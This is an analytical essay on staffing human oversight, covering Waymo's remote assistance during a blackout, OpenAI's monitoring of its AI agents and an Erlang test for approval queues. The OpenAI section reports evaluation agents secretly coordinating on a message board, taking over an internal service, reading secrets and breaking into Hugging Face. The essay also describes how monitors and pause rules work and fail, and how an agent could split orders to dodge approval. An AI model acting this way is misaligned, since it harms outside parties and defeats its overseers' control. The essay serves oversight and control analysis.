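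On 2 March 2026, a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the blackout. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports in its summary that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

The first of these figures is a count of stops. According to Waymo's filing, 829 cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops, almost two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Some stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

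Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, more than three quarters of the crossings had none. The system therefore worked for most crossings, but a few minutes' delay can do serious harm if the car is in the wrong place. Stalled cars blocked the city's transit vehicles in seven reported incidents, one of which lasted 41 minutes. Another car blocked a unit on its way to a fire, and firefighters at the burning substation had to move a different car.

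Police, firefighters and dispatchers had to wait in a separate queue for Waymo's hotline. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had also failed in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes. The company addressed that problem only after the mayor sent a text. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) notes that a state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds.

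### Why ordinary days are a poor guide

The usual staffing formulas assume that requests are independent. As an illustration, suppose 800 cars each need an agent 2 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons. On average 16 cars need one at any moment, with a standard deviation of about 4, so a team of 28 would almost always have someone free. If a blackout makes a quarter of the cars need an agent at once, 200 cars compete for those 28 people. The planner could study years of ordinary days without seeing anything close to this, because independent requests almost never coincide on such a scale. (AI agents that run the same model can also produce many flags at once for a shared reason.)

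Pooling works because different cars usually need help at different times. A worldwide team can handle trouble in one city if that city has a small share of the fleet, but San Francisco's share was large. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars at the time, so up to a third of it drove through the affected area that day.

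The queue should have been partly self-limiting, as on a hospital ward, because only 829 cars could send requests and a car already waiting had little need to send another. But a car that got its answer drove on to the next dark signal and might need help again, much as emergency patients return to the doctor in Erlang-R. Faster answers would have helped each car but also brought its next request sooner.

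In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith points to images of stalled robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and argues that agents may need to free particular cars before others can move. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival could tell a car to proceed while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer. The standard formulas don't account for this, because they assume that one customer's wait doesn't create work for anyone else.

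### How long a backlog lasts

As at the alarm desk, only spare capacity clears a backlog:

time to clear = requests waiting / (requests finished per hour − new requests per hour)

Waymo does not publish its own numbers, so the following are illustrative. A team can finish 1,000 requests an hour and normally receives 950. During a one-hour burst it receives 1,500, so 500 are waiting when the burst ends. If demand immediately returns to normal, the team reduces the backlog by only 50 requests an hour and needs ten hours to clear it.

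| After the burst | Finished per hour | New per hour | Time to clear 500 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal demand | 1,000 | 950 | 10 h |
| 10 percent more staff | 1,100 | 950 | 3 h 20 min |
| 10 percent fewer new requests | 1,000 | 855 | 3 h 27 min |
| Half as many new requests | 1,000 | 475 | 57 min |
| 3 in 100 requests cause another | 1,000 | 980 | 25 h |
| 5 in 100 requests cause another | 1,000 | 1,000 | Never |

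The last two rows represent cars that stall behind other stalled cars. When a team has only 5 percent of its capacity to spare, a knock-on effect of 5 percent uses all of it. A team with the same capacity but a normal demand of 700 would clear the 500 requests in two hours even with that knock-on effect.

The trouble continued after Waymo suspended its service on 20 December. Reports to the city peaked over the next two hours, possibly because a backlog was still clearing, although people may also have reported some incidents late. The cars still had to drive through the same streets to reach a parking place or depot. Waymo also let passengers finish their trips. The Voice of San Francisco quotes Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response programme, as saying that this was why Waymo had not paused the service and cancelled trips immediately.

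### How many agents Waymo has

According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined at the hearing to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. But the company had published both numbers two weeks earlier in *Advice, not control*: about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars as of 17 February 2026, or about one agent for every 43 cars. KQED and The Voice of San Francisco also report the figure of 70 in their accounts of the hearing. None of these sources gives the number of agents on duty during the blackout.

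The ratio alone doesn't show whether the team is large enough. Waymo's cars provide over 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour, so 70 agents can spend an average of at most 1.75 minutes on each ride. To calculate utilisation, a planner also needs to know how many requests a ride generates and how long each one takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. In January, Waymo's counsel claimed that the number of stops during the blackout was confidential, according to the transcript in CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), but the company released it three weeks later.

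A rough calculation suggests that a simple shortage of agents may not fully explain the delays. If 70 agents were on duty, half their time was free, and each confirmation took one minute, they could have confirmed 2,100 crossings an hour. If the cars had made all 7,000 crossings between 5 and 8 p.m. and asked for help at every one, they would have sent about 2,300 requests an hour, only slightly more than the agents could handle. The real rate was probably lower, because Waymo describes the requests as occasional and many of the crossings must have come earlier or later. So the agents probably had much less free time than assumed here, or the requests took much longer than a minute, or something else delayed the answers.

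Smith suggests three possible explanations. Waymo may have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which could cause far worse delays than the capacity shortage alone. The cars may have rejected everything the agents could recommend. Or the outage may have cut off wireless communication with the cars. LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* quotes a Waymo spokesperson who partly blamed the outage's effect on local connectivity, but the company's January filing attributes the slow answers to the volume of requests. Adding agents would not shorten delays caused by lost connectivity.

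### A model with batches of requests

Six years before the blackout, *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) calculated how many people a remote centre needs if they replace the safety drivers who sit in test cars. The paper focused on look-ahead assistance. When a car approaches a situation it may not be able to handle, a computer simulates many ways the next moments could unfold. It sends each version to a remote worker, who chooses or draws a path, so the car has an answer ready for whichever one occurs.

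One car's request therefore creates a batch of jobs at the same instant. Bigger batches make the car safer, because they cover more possibilities or let several people check the same one, but they also make the centre's workload more uneven. Daw and colleagues choose the number of workers, c, so that the chance of exceeding the centre's capacity stays below a small target ε. They use two versions of the target:

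P(Q ≥ c) ≤ ε  (at least part of a new batch can start at once)

P(Q + B > c) ≤ ε  (the whole batch can start at once)

Q is the number of jobs already at the centre and B is the size of the new batch. If jobs arrived one at a time, the two targets would be the same.

A variant of the square-root rule gives a feel for the effect. With exponential service times and batches of b jobs, the number of people kept busy if staff were unlimited has a standard deviation of √(a(b + 1)/2) instead of √a, so the rule becomes

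c = a + β√(a(b + 1)/2)

With an offered load of 100 and β = 1, a centre needs 110 people if jobs come singly, 120 if they come in batches of seven and 150 if they come in batches of 49. The average amount of work is the same in all three cases.

This rule relies on a normal distribution, which fits badly when requests are rare. Daw and colleagues instead prove that, as batches and staff grow in proportion, the workload behaves like the level of a reservoir. Each batch raises the level suddenly, and the workers drain it at a steady, predictable rate because random differences between jobs average out. Existing mathematical results for reservoirs then give the chance that the workload exceeds the centre's capacity.

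The model assumes that batch sizes are independent of one another, and so are the service times of individual jobs, although Daw and colleagues also test dependence within a batch numerically. Their general theorems allow the timing of batches to vary or be correlated, and they mention that cars travelling close together could produce "batches of batches". But the formulas for team size assume that batches arrive as a Poisson process, at a constant rate and independently of each other. Under that assumption, one car can send many jobs at once, but its need for help doesn't make another car's more likely.

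A planner could model a blackout by treating all the affected cars as one batch. To start on 829 simultaneous requests without delay, the centre would need 829 free agents, the same number as if each car had its own safety driver. Daw and colleagues conclude that remote centres need substantially fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car would. This is convincing for ordinary driving, because cars rarely need help at the same time. The saving disappears in a blackout, which is the event a city would most want the company to plan for.

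The data they use have the same limitation. They estimate arrival rates from California's reports of disengagements, in which a test car's automation hands control to a human. Waymo had one per 11,154 miles in the 2018 reports. Its fleet now averages about eight miles an hour per car around the clock, so at the 2018 rate 829 cars would have six or seven disengagements in 11 hours. The cars had 1,593 long stops during the blackout. Disengagements and stops are different events, so comparing them overstates the error, but no estimate based on average miles would have prepared a team for that evening.

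### Reducing requests at their source

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests its cars send about dark signals. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context, so they need fewer confirmations. The company introduced these confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and its counsel told the commission in January that they had worked in smaller outages. But the number of checks grows with both the number of cars and the number of dark signals. If cars cross signals at random, a fleet ten times as large would send about ten times as many requests in an outage of the same size, and about a hundred times as many if the outage also darkened ten times as many signals.

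Lowering demand works faster than calling in extra agents, because one update reaches every car. In the illustrative table, halving new requests clears the backlog in under an hour. However, cars then cross some intersections without a human check, at a time when other drivers may be behaving erratically. A moderation platform makes the same trade when it sends fewer posts to reviewers. If agents nearly always told the cars to go ahead, skipping the checks makes little difference to safety. Waymo's accounts of the blackout don't include how often they did, so outsiders can't tell how much safety the checks provided.

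The company has also set up alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. These could help a great deal, because 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension of service. In the illustrative example, ending the burst after half an hour would halve the backlog and the time needed to clear it. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. He seems right about the delay, but the decision to rely on so many confirmations was a matter of software design as well as management.

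SFCTA lists two further changes: more training for the people who answer the emergency hotline, and a triage system that ranks operational problems by priority. Triage reduces new requests if agents deal first with cars that block other cars, and makes the remaining delays less harmful if they deal first with cars that block ambulances, but it doesn't let agents finish more requests.

It is less clear how many extra staff Waymo could call on in another emergency. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, told the hearing that the company can increase the number of agents as demand rises, but Cooper could not say how many people it had added to handle surges. Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate for "the day-to-day" but not for disasters. Insurance Journal reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the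 government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Cummings and Koopman both want extra permit conditions for large fleets. A company that judges its staffing by average utilisation has little reason to keep staff in reserve for emergencies, because the extra people would be idle nearly every day.

Marking blackout zones also removes only one common cause. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). More agents could not have recharged those cars or cleared the road. Later that month, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for new standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo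 meltdown*, 2026).

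## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

Waymo's remote staff fell behind because too many requests came in at once. At OpenAI, the people who review the company's own AI agents have normally received very few cases. An AI model screens the agents' sessions and sends people only the suspicious ones. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's security staff investigated two alerts about agents in another part of the company, but the agents' tests continued or soon resumed. Agents in these tests then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Staff had responded to both alerts, so a shortage of reviewers does not explain what went wrong.

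### From a coding session to an alert

In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed how it monitors the AI agents its staff use to write code. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session after it ends, including the whole conversation, the agent's commands and their results, and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). The monitor checks for behaviour that departs from what the user wanted or breaks the company's security rules, and it assigns each suspicious case a category and a severity. Safety and security staff investigate the cases it escalates.

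Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of which came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real session triggered a highest-severity alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. Less than 0.1 percent of the agents' traffic, mostly from custom or local setups, was not monitored.

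The agents' main fault was trying too hard to get around restrictions to finish a task. In one case, OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this. Rewording them made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them. Like Waymo's software update after the blackout, the rewording reduced the number of cases at their source.

### What "30 minutes" measures

OpenAI has used the figure of 30 minutes for three different intervals, which are easy to confuse.

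| Described in | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | An agent's session ends | The monitor has reviewed the session |
| August 2026 | Monitoring brings concerning activity to light | The system notifies staff |
| August 2026 | Staff receive a page about a severe alert | Staff have ruled out a false alarm or are expected to pause the work |

The March figure includes only the time the software takes, not the time an alert waits for a person or the time that person needs to decide. It also starts at the end of a session, so if an agent did something harmful in the first minute of a six-hour session, the monitor might not flag it until six and a half hours later. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI hoped a faster monitor could eventually check actions before the agent took them.

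Erlang C counts waiting time from when a case reaches the team, so a planner first has to subtract the software's delay from the response window. If someone must stop an agent within two hours and the monitor takes 30 minutes, that leaves 90 minutes for the wait and the review combined.

### About seven alerts a day

A thousand alerts in five months is 6.7 a day, or one every three and a half hours. The March figures don't include how long staff spent on each alert, so the table uses three assumed averages. For each average, it shows the share of alerts that would wait more than half an hour for a free reviewer under Erlang C, if alerts arrived at random around the clock.

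| Average review | Offered load | One on duty | Two on duty | Three on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.07 | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 hour | 0.28 | 19% | 1.4% | under 0.1% |
| 3 hours | 0.83 | 81% | 20% | 4% |

If each review took one hour, the alerts would take up little more than a quarter of one person's time, and two people could start on almost 99 percent of them within half an hour. Even if each review took three hours, three people would be enough for most purposes. Average staffing is therefore not the constraint, but it would be without the monitor, since reading 20 million sessions at five minutes each would keep about 460 people busy day and night for five months.

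The size of a team like this depends more on covering every hour than on the workload. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or seven with the 40 percent shrinkage that some call centres have. With one-hour reviews, the person on duty would have no alert to work on 72 percent of the time. A company can avoid this idle time by keeping people on call instead, but Erlang C assumes that a free person starts work immediately, and someone who is asleep when the page comes can't. The time it takes them to wake up, log in and understand the situation can easily be longer than any wait in the queue.

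Much of the burden of OpenAI's monitoring is computational. The monitoring that the company introduced after the Hugging Face incident reportedly adds about 20% to compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

### How much a low count proves

The number of alerts depends on where OpenAI sets the threshold, as it does for a moderation platform. The monitor raised a moderate alert for at most one session in 20,000. At one session in 1,000, staff would have received at least 133 alerts a day, and one-hour reviews would have kept between five and six people busy around the clock.

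A low count could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed a lot. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses problems in real traffic. The best evidence for the monitor is that it flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and found others that nobody had reported. This is encouraging, but its strength as evidence depends on how many reports there were. If there were 30, a monitor that misses 5 percent of such cases would still have about a one-in-five chance of catching them all. Employees also probably notice the most conspicuous cases, which a monitor should find easiest.

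The arrival rate can also change with each new model. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what people intended) as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A planner relying on Sol's rate would have expected about twice as many of these flags. A planner could also underestimate the load. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work for very long periods and took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused internal use of the model.

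Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows a session as it unfolds and can pause it to ask the user to take a closer look. The user can let the model continue if the alarm was false. Users review only their own sessions, so there is no central queue to staff. The drawback is that the person judging the alarm also wants the task finished. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often. Such tuning is another way the arrival rate of alarms can change without any change in the agents.

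By late October, cases passed through four automated layers before a human response. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as probes of the model's internal activations, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The last two could shorten human reviews by collecting evidence in advance. They could also lengthen the average review if they settle the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people, as can happen in content moderation. Review times from the old system would not show a planner which effect was larger.

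### The alerts before and after the Hugging Face break-in

In summer 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The evaluation at the centre of the Hugging Face incident is called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran the agents in an environment that was meant to be isolated, with some of its usual safeguards off. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations. The alerts came from other tools that watch computer systems for signs of intrusion or failure.

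On the same day in August, OpenAI published a longer technical report on the incident. The table combines the two accounts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
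| 5 July | After an outage, monitoring raises an alert; responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service and shut the service down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A security tool at OpenAI raises another alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |
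| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were behind the incident at Hugging Face |

On 27 June, the responders got most of the facts right, including which evaluation the activity came from and that its agents were using an internal service as a message board. They then made the wrong decision about what to do. One possible reason is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so signs of hacking may have looked like the test working as planned. Similarly, nurses who hear an alarm may stay away because a medical team is already with the patient. Such context is usually a good guide, which makes it hard to know when to disregard it.

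The responders on 5 July acted much more firmly, taking the service offline, revoking the agents' credentials and blocking the weakness they had found. But those in charge did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. One team had seen signs of it in May, and responders had identified the board eight days earlier. They repaired a security fault but did not treat the agents' behaviour as a problem in itself. By 8 July, agents had internet access again and had built a new message board.

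Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely agrees. It writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in its shorter account that they "should have".

The alert of 19 July is the only one of the three where speed was clearly a problem. Responders began to stop the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. According to OpenAI, one of the agents' most serious actions came at 14:43 UTC, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, when they read 956 secrets, such as access keys, from the company's own systems. The published timeline doesn't include when someone first looked at the alert, so the delay could have been a wait for a responder, a long investigation or both.

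The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The other two dates also fell on weekends: Saturday 27 June and Sunday 5 July, the day after Independence Day. Three alerts are too few to show that weekend staffing made a difference, and OpenAI does not list it as a cause. But they illustrate why an average of seven alerts a day is a poor basis for planning a rota.

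### A timely answer and a correct one

In an Erlang model, the alert of 27 June counts as served, because someone looked into it, reached a decision and closed the case. A manager who tracked only waiting times would have seen nothing wrong.

A simple extension multiplies two shares:

real problems caught in time = answered in time × judged correctly

The team of two with one-hour reviews starts on 98.6 percent of alerts within half an hour. If it misjudges one real problem in five, it catches 79 percent of real problems in time. Adding a third person raises this to 80 percent, because hardly any alerts were late, while halving the rate of misjudgement raises it to 89 percent. These figures assume that staff are as accurate on late alerts as on prompt ones. A team with so light a load would therefore do better to spend money on training, better evidence and second opinions before hiring more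 people to shorten the queue. Extra staff would still help if they gave each reviewer more time to think or brought in the right expertise.

Wrong answers also distort the formula's inputs. Someone who dismisses alerts quickly has a short service time, which lowers the offered load and makes the team look overstaffed. The problem may then come back as a much larger case. The response after 19 July involved teams across OpenAI, outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike. If one dismissal in a hundred led to a response that took 1,000 hours of work, each dismissal would lead to an average of ten hours of later work, ten times as long as a one-hour review. Emergency patients in the Erlang-R model also return, but they do so because their treatment has several stages, and better decisions by the doctor would not prevent most of those visits.

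The formula also assumes that it doesn't matter who handles which alert. At OpenAI, each warning would have looked more serious when read alongside the earlier ones. A bigger pool of responders shortens the wait but makes it less likely that the person who handles the second alert also handled the first. Pooling can therefore make judgements worse unless responders keep and read a shared record.

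### One cause and hundreds of agents

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted the agents involved. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on one message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, over 90 percent quickly joined in.

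Nobody knows how many flags the chain-of-thought monitor would have raised, because it wasn't running. If it had raised one for each agent in the attack, there would have been 700, as many as the coding monitor produced in three and a half months. At an hour per flag, two reviewers who also kept up with their usual alerts would have needed 17 days to review them all. They could not have predicted such a surge from the March figures. If alerts arrived independently at the average rate in those figures, an hour with ten or more would occur about once in 200 million years.

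The Waymo backlog took a long time to clear partly because agents had to answer each car separately. At OpenAI, a single decision to stop the evaluation would have dealt with all 700 flags, if someone had noticed what they had in common. Software that groups flags by cause would have helped far more than extra reviewers. But if a responder misjudges the first flag in a group and closes the others as duplicates, the same mistake applies to all of them.

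Stopping everything at once also requires the right tools. In August, OpenAI was developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task.

### The rules OpenAI set in August

Under OpenAI's plan after the incident, its chain-of-thought monitors are connected to a system that should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts, such as those for crossing a critical security boundary, page people at any hour. OpenAI expects those people to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

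This covers the case where somebody answers the page and remains unsure. It doesn't cover the case where nobody answers. OpenAI was still working on software that would end an evaluation automatically if the people it paged did not respond within a short time, so in August a pause still depended on a human being awake. The company's eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. (Some proposed systems go further and refuse by default whatever a human has not approved.)

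The 30-minute limit changes what a planner has to calculate. Under Erlang C, a difficult case takes longer, and the AI agent may keep running in the meantime. Under the new rule, staff can investigate for as long as they like, but the agent should be paused after half an hour. If the system and the staff both meet their targets, at most an hour passes between the discovery of a problem and the pause. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. An hour would be far too long if an agent were about to delete a database.

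Some harmless work will be paused because investigations won't always finish within 30 minutes. If investigation times are exponentially distributed with a mean of an hour, 61 percent will be unfinished after 30 minutes, compared with 14 percent if the mean is 15 minutes. At seven severe alerts a day, that would mean about four pauses a day in the first case and one in the second. Severe alerts should be much rarer than that, since the coding monitor raised none from real use in five months. But OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Agents in these settings may set off more alerts than coding assistants do, particularly in tests where they are asked to hack.

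It is less certain that the pause rule would have changed the decision of 27 June. Read literally, the rule would have changed it, because the alert was genuine and nobody could have shown that it was false. In practice, staff who believed that a hacking test was behaving normally might have called it a false alarm well before the deadline. Two other parts of the plan address this more directly. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, so responders would have less room to decide that such behaviour was acceptable. The company also plans to decide who may approve a restart, which was the decision that mattered most after 5 July.

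OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be somewhat optimistic as a guide to future incidents, which may look different. OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognise these particular behaviours during the investigation, when the company already knew what to look for. A day's warning is also much less than OpenAI had in June, when the first security alert came two weeks before the break-in.

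The new pages could still lead to better decisions because they would include different evidence. The June alert reported unusual network traffic, which responders had to interpret. A chain-of-thought monitor can show them an agent's reasoning. During the attack, one agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" before it continued.

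## An Erlang staffing test for AI agents that ask permission

OpenAI's staff pause an agent that has already begun to act, but some other systems make the agent ask a person and wait for an answer before acting. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes judging such systems by Erlang C, a telephone formula that it applies almost unchanged. Under this test, human oversight is too slow to count if the mean wait for a reviewer is longer than the response window.

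### From a request to a ruling

SARC, short for state, action space, reward and constraints, is a design for software that checks an agent's actions against written rules. Some rules block an action, and others only record it or slow the agent down. A third group suspends the action and sends it to a person, and the agent waits while that person decides whether to approve, refuse or change it.

Besanson treats these requests as an M/M/c queue and defines the arrival rate per agent, so a planner has to multiply it by the number of agents before using the formula.

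If the mean wait exceeds the response window, the company can add reviewers, send them fewer requests, or block that kind of action. It can also have the software refuse any request still unanswered when the window closes. SARC requires this refusal rule in any case, because an agent that could proceed without an answer would escape oversight whenever requests piled up.

Besanson's advice on sending fewer requests is confusing. It recommends "tightening" the rule that triggers a request, but also explains that tightening it produces more requests, which would lengthen the queue. A clearer suggestion is to tell the agent the rules in advance, so it proposes fewer actions that need a ruling. However, an agent that knows orders above a certain amount need approval could split a large order in two to avoid it.

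### What Article 14 requires

Besanson bases the test on Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

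Besanson takes "effectively" to imply that a reviewer is available when a request arrives. That reading is sensible, but the article sets no maximum wait or team size. It specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. Two reviews per case double the load on the queue. Under the article, overseers should also stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, but a test of waiting times can't measure that awareness.

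Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Besanson's main example, a purchasing agent, shows how a company could turn the article into a rule for software. But the article would probably not bind that agent, because purchasing is not among the Annex III areas in the paper's table.

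### Two reviewers and a ten-minute window

In the example, an agent places purchase orders for a company. The software holds any order worth €50,000 or more and requests a manager's approval. If no manager decides within 600 seconds, the software rejects the order.

Suppose the managers get 18 requests an hour and need five minutes for each on average. The offered load is 1.5. With two reviewers, S = 2.5 and X = 1.5² / (2 × 0.25) = 4.5, so the chance of waiting is 4.5/7, or 64 percent. The pair can finish 24 requests an hour, six more than arrive:

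mean wait = 0.643 / 6 hours = 6.4 minutes

share that wait over 10 minutes = 0.643 × exp(−6/6) = 0.24

The pair passes Besanson's test with more than three minutes to spare, but reviewers don't even open 24 percent of the requests within the window.

The result holds for other numbers too. When a team only just passes, the mean wait equals the window, and the share of requests that wait longer than the window is C · exp(−C), where C is the chance that a request has to wait at all. For a busy team, C is close to 1, so the share is close to 37 percent. The mean looks acceptable because the requests that don't wait at all offset the long waits.

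Besanson's test also leaves out the review itself, although the software needs a ruling within 600 seconds. The mean wait plus the mean review is 11.4 minutes, so the two-person team fails even a test based on averages once the review is included. A better test would limit the share of requests that have no ruling by the end of the window. With g = cμ − λ, the margin by which the team gains on the queue, Erlang C gives this share as

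(1 − C) · exp(−μt) + C · (μ · exp(−gt) − g · exp(−μt)) / (μ − g)

The first term covers requests that a reviewer takes at once, and the second covers those that wait first.

| Reviewers | Utilisation | Mean wait | Review not begun after 10 min | No ruling after 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6 min 26 s | 24% | 43% |
| 3 | 50% | 47 s | 1.2% | 18% |
| 4 | 38% | 9 s | under 0.1% | 14% |

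With a third reviewer, almost no reviews start late, but 18 percent of requests still don't get a timely ruling. Hiring more reviewers hardly helps, because if review times are exponentially distributed with a mean of five minutes, 13.5 percent of reviews last more than ten minutes. None would if every review took exactly five minutes, so the answer depends heavily on how review times vary as well as on their average.

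Besanson's simulation of a purchasing agent has the same problem at a lighter load. It assumes two reviewers who take six minutes per request on average and are busy 42 percent of the time. The mean wait for a reviewer is only 77 seconds, but by the formula above, 26 percent of requests would have no ruling after ten minutes. The published results include the number of requests sent to reviewers but not the number that would time out.

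If the agents asked half as often, the mean wait with two reviewers would be 49 seconds, almost the same as with three reviewers at the full rate. Besanson expects halving the requests to help more than adding staff when the queue is saturated.

A longer window may be the cheapest remedy. Besanson defines the window as the time within which an action can be undone without growing cost, but the software holds each purchase order before it is placed, so there is nothing to undo, and the ten-minute limit is a business decision. If the company could wait an hour for each order, two reviewers would rule on 99.7 percent of requests in time.

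### Refused requests leave the queue

The 24 percent figure is too high for a system that refuses requests when time runs out. SARC removes timed-out requests from the queue and those behind them move up, so a model with abandonment fits better than Erlang C.

If the software refuses a request only when no reviewer has opened it within the window, a short formula corrects the Erlang C result. Let w be the share that Erlang C puts past the window:

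share refused = (1 − ρ)w / (1 − ρw)

With two reviewers, ρ is 0.75 and w is 0.236, so the software refuses 7 percent of requests for lack of a reviewer, or about twelve large orders over a nine-hour day. With three reviewers, it refuses 0.6 percent, or about one large order a day.

The result depends on the limit being fixed. *M/M/c Queues and the Poisson Clumping Heuristic* (2019) sets out the usual Erlang A formulas, which assume random limits. With limits that average ten minutes, the formulas give 15 percent for two reviewers, because many of the limits are much shorter than that.

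Standard abandonment models, such as the one in *Fluid Models of Many-server Queues with Abandonment* (2009), also assume that a customer who has reached a server stays until the service ends. SARC's clock keeps running during the review, so the software can refuse an order while a manager is still reading it. At least 13.5 percent of requests must then be refused, because their reviews alone outlast the clock. The share refused can't exceed the share that Erlang C leaves without a ruling in time, since removing requests early never makes the others wait longer. The range is therefore 14 to 43 percent for two reviewers and 14 to 18 percent for three. A company could avoid most of these refusals by stopping the clock when a reviewer opens the request. This would reduce safety little, since the order is on hold anyway.

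### When refusal is the safe choice

If requests are refused on timeout, long waits make the agent less useful but not more dangerous. A purchase order that nobody answers doesn't go through. This differs from alarm response, where a patient may come to harm if nobody answers their call.

Besanson's sample specification weights letting an invalid order through 50 times as heavily as blocking a valid one. With those weights, refusing unreviewed orders is better than letting them through if more than about 2 percent of them are invalid. If a company's large orders are invalid less often than that, the same weights favour letting them through, although SARC forbids this.

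Other designs handle the timeout differently. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a security specification for AI agents, recommends refusal when a human approver does not answer in time. For actions deferred until the system has more information, it makes refusal the required default and limits how many can accumulate in one session. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets the organisation choose between ending the action and holding it. Its examples of actions that need approval include permanently blocking a bank account. If thieves were emptying that account, either refusing or holding the request would let them continue. Doing nothing is not safe for requests like this one, so the company needs either enough reviewers to answer in time or a temporary measure that the agent can take alone.

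### Agents that ask again

Abandonment normally keeps a queue stable under any load, as *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) notes, but it no longer does so if refused requests come back.

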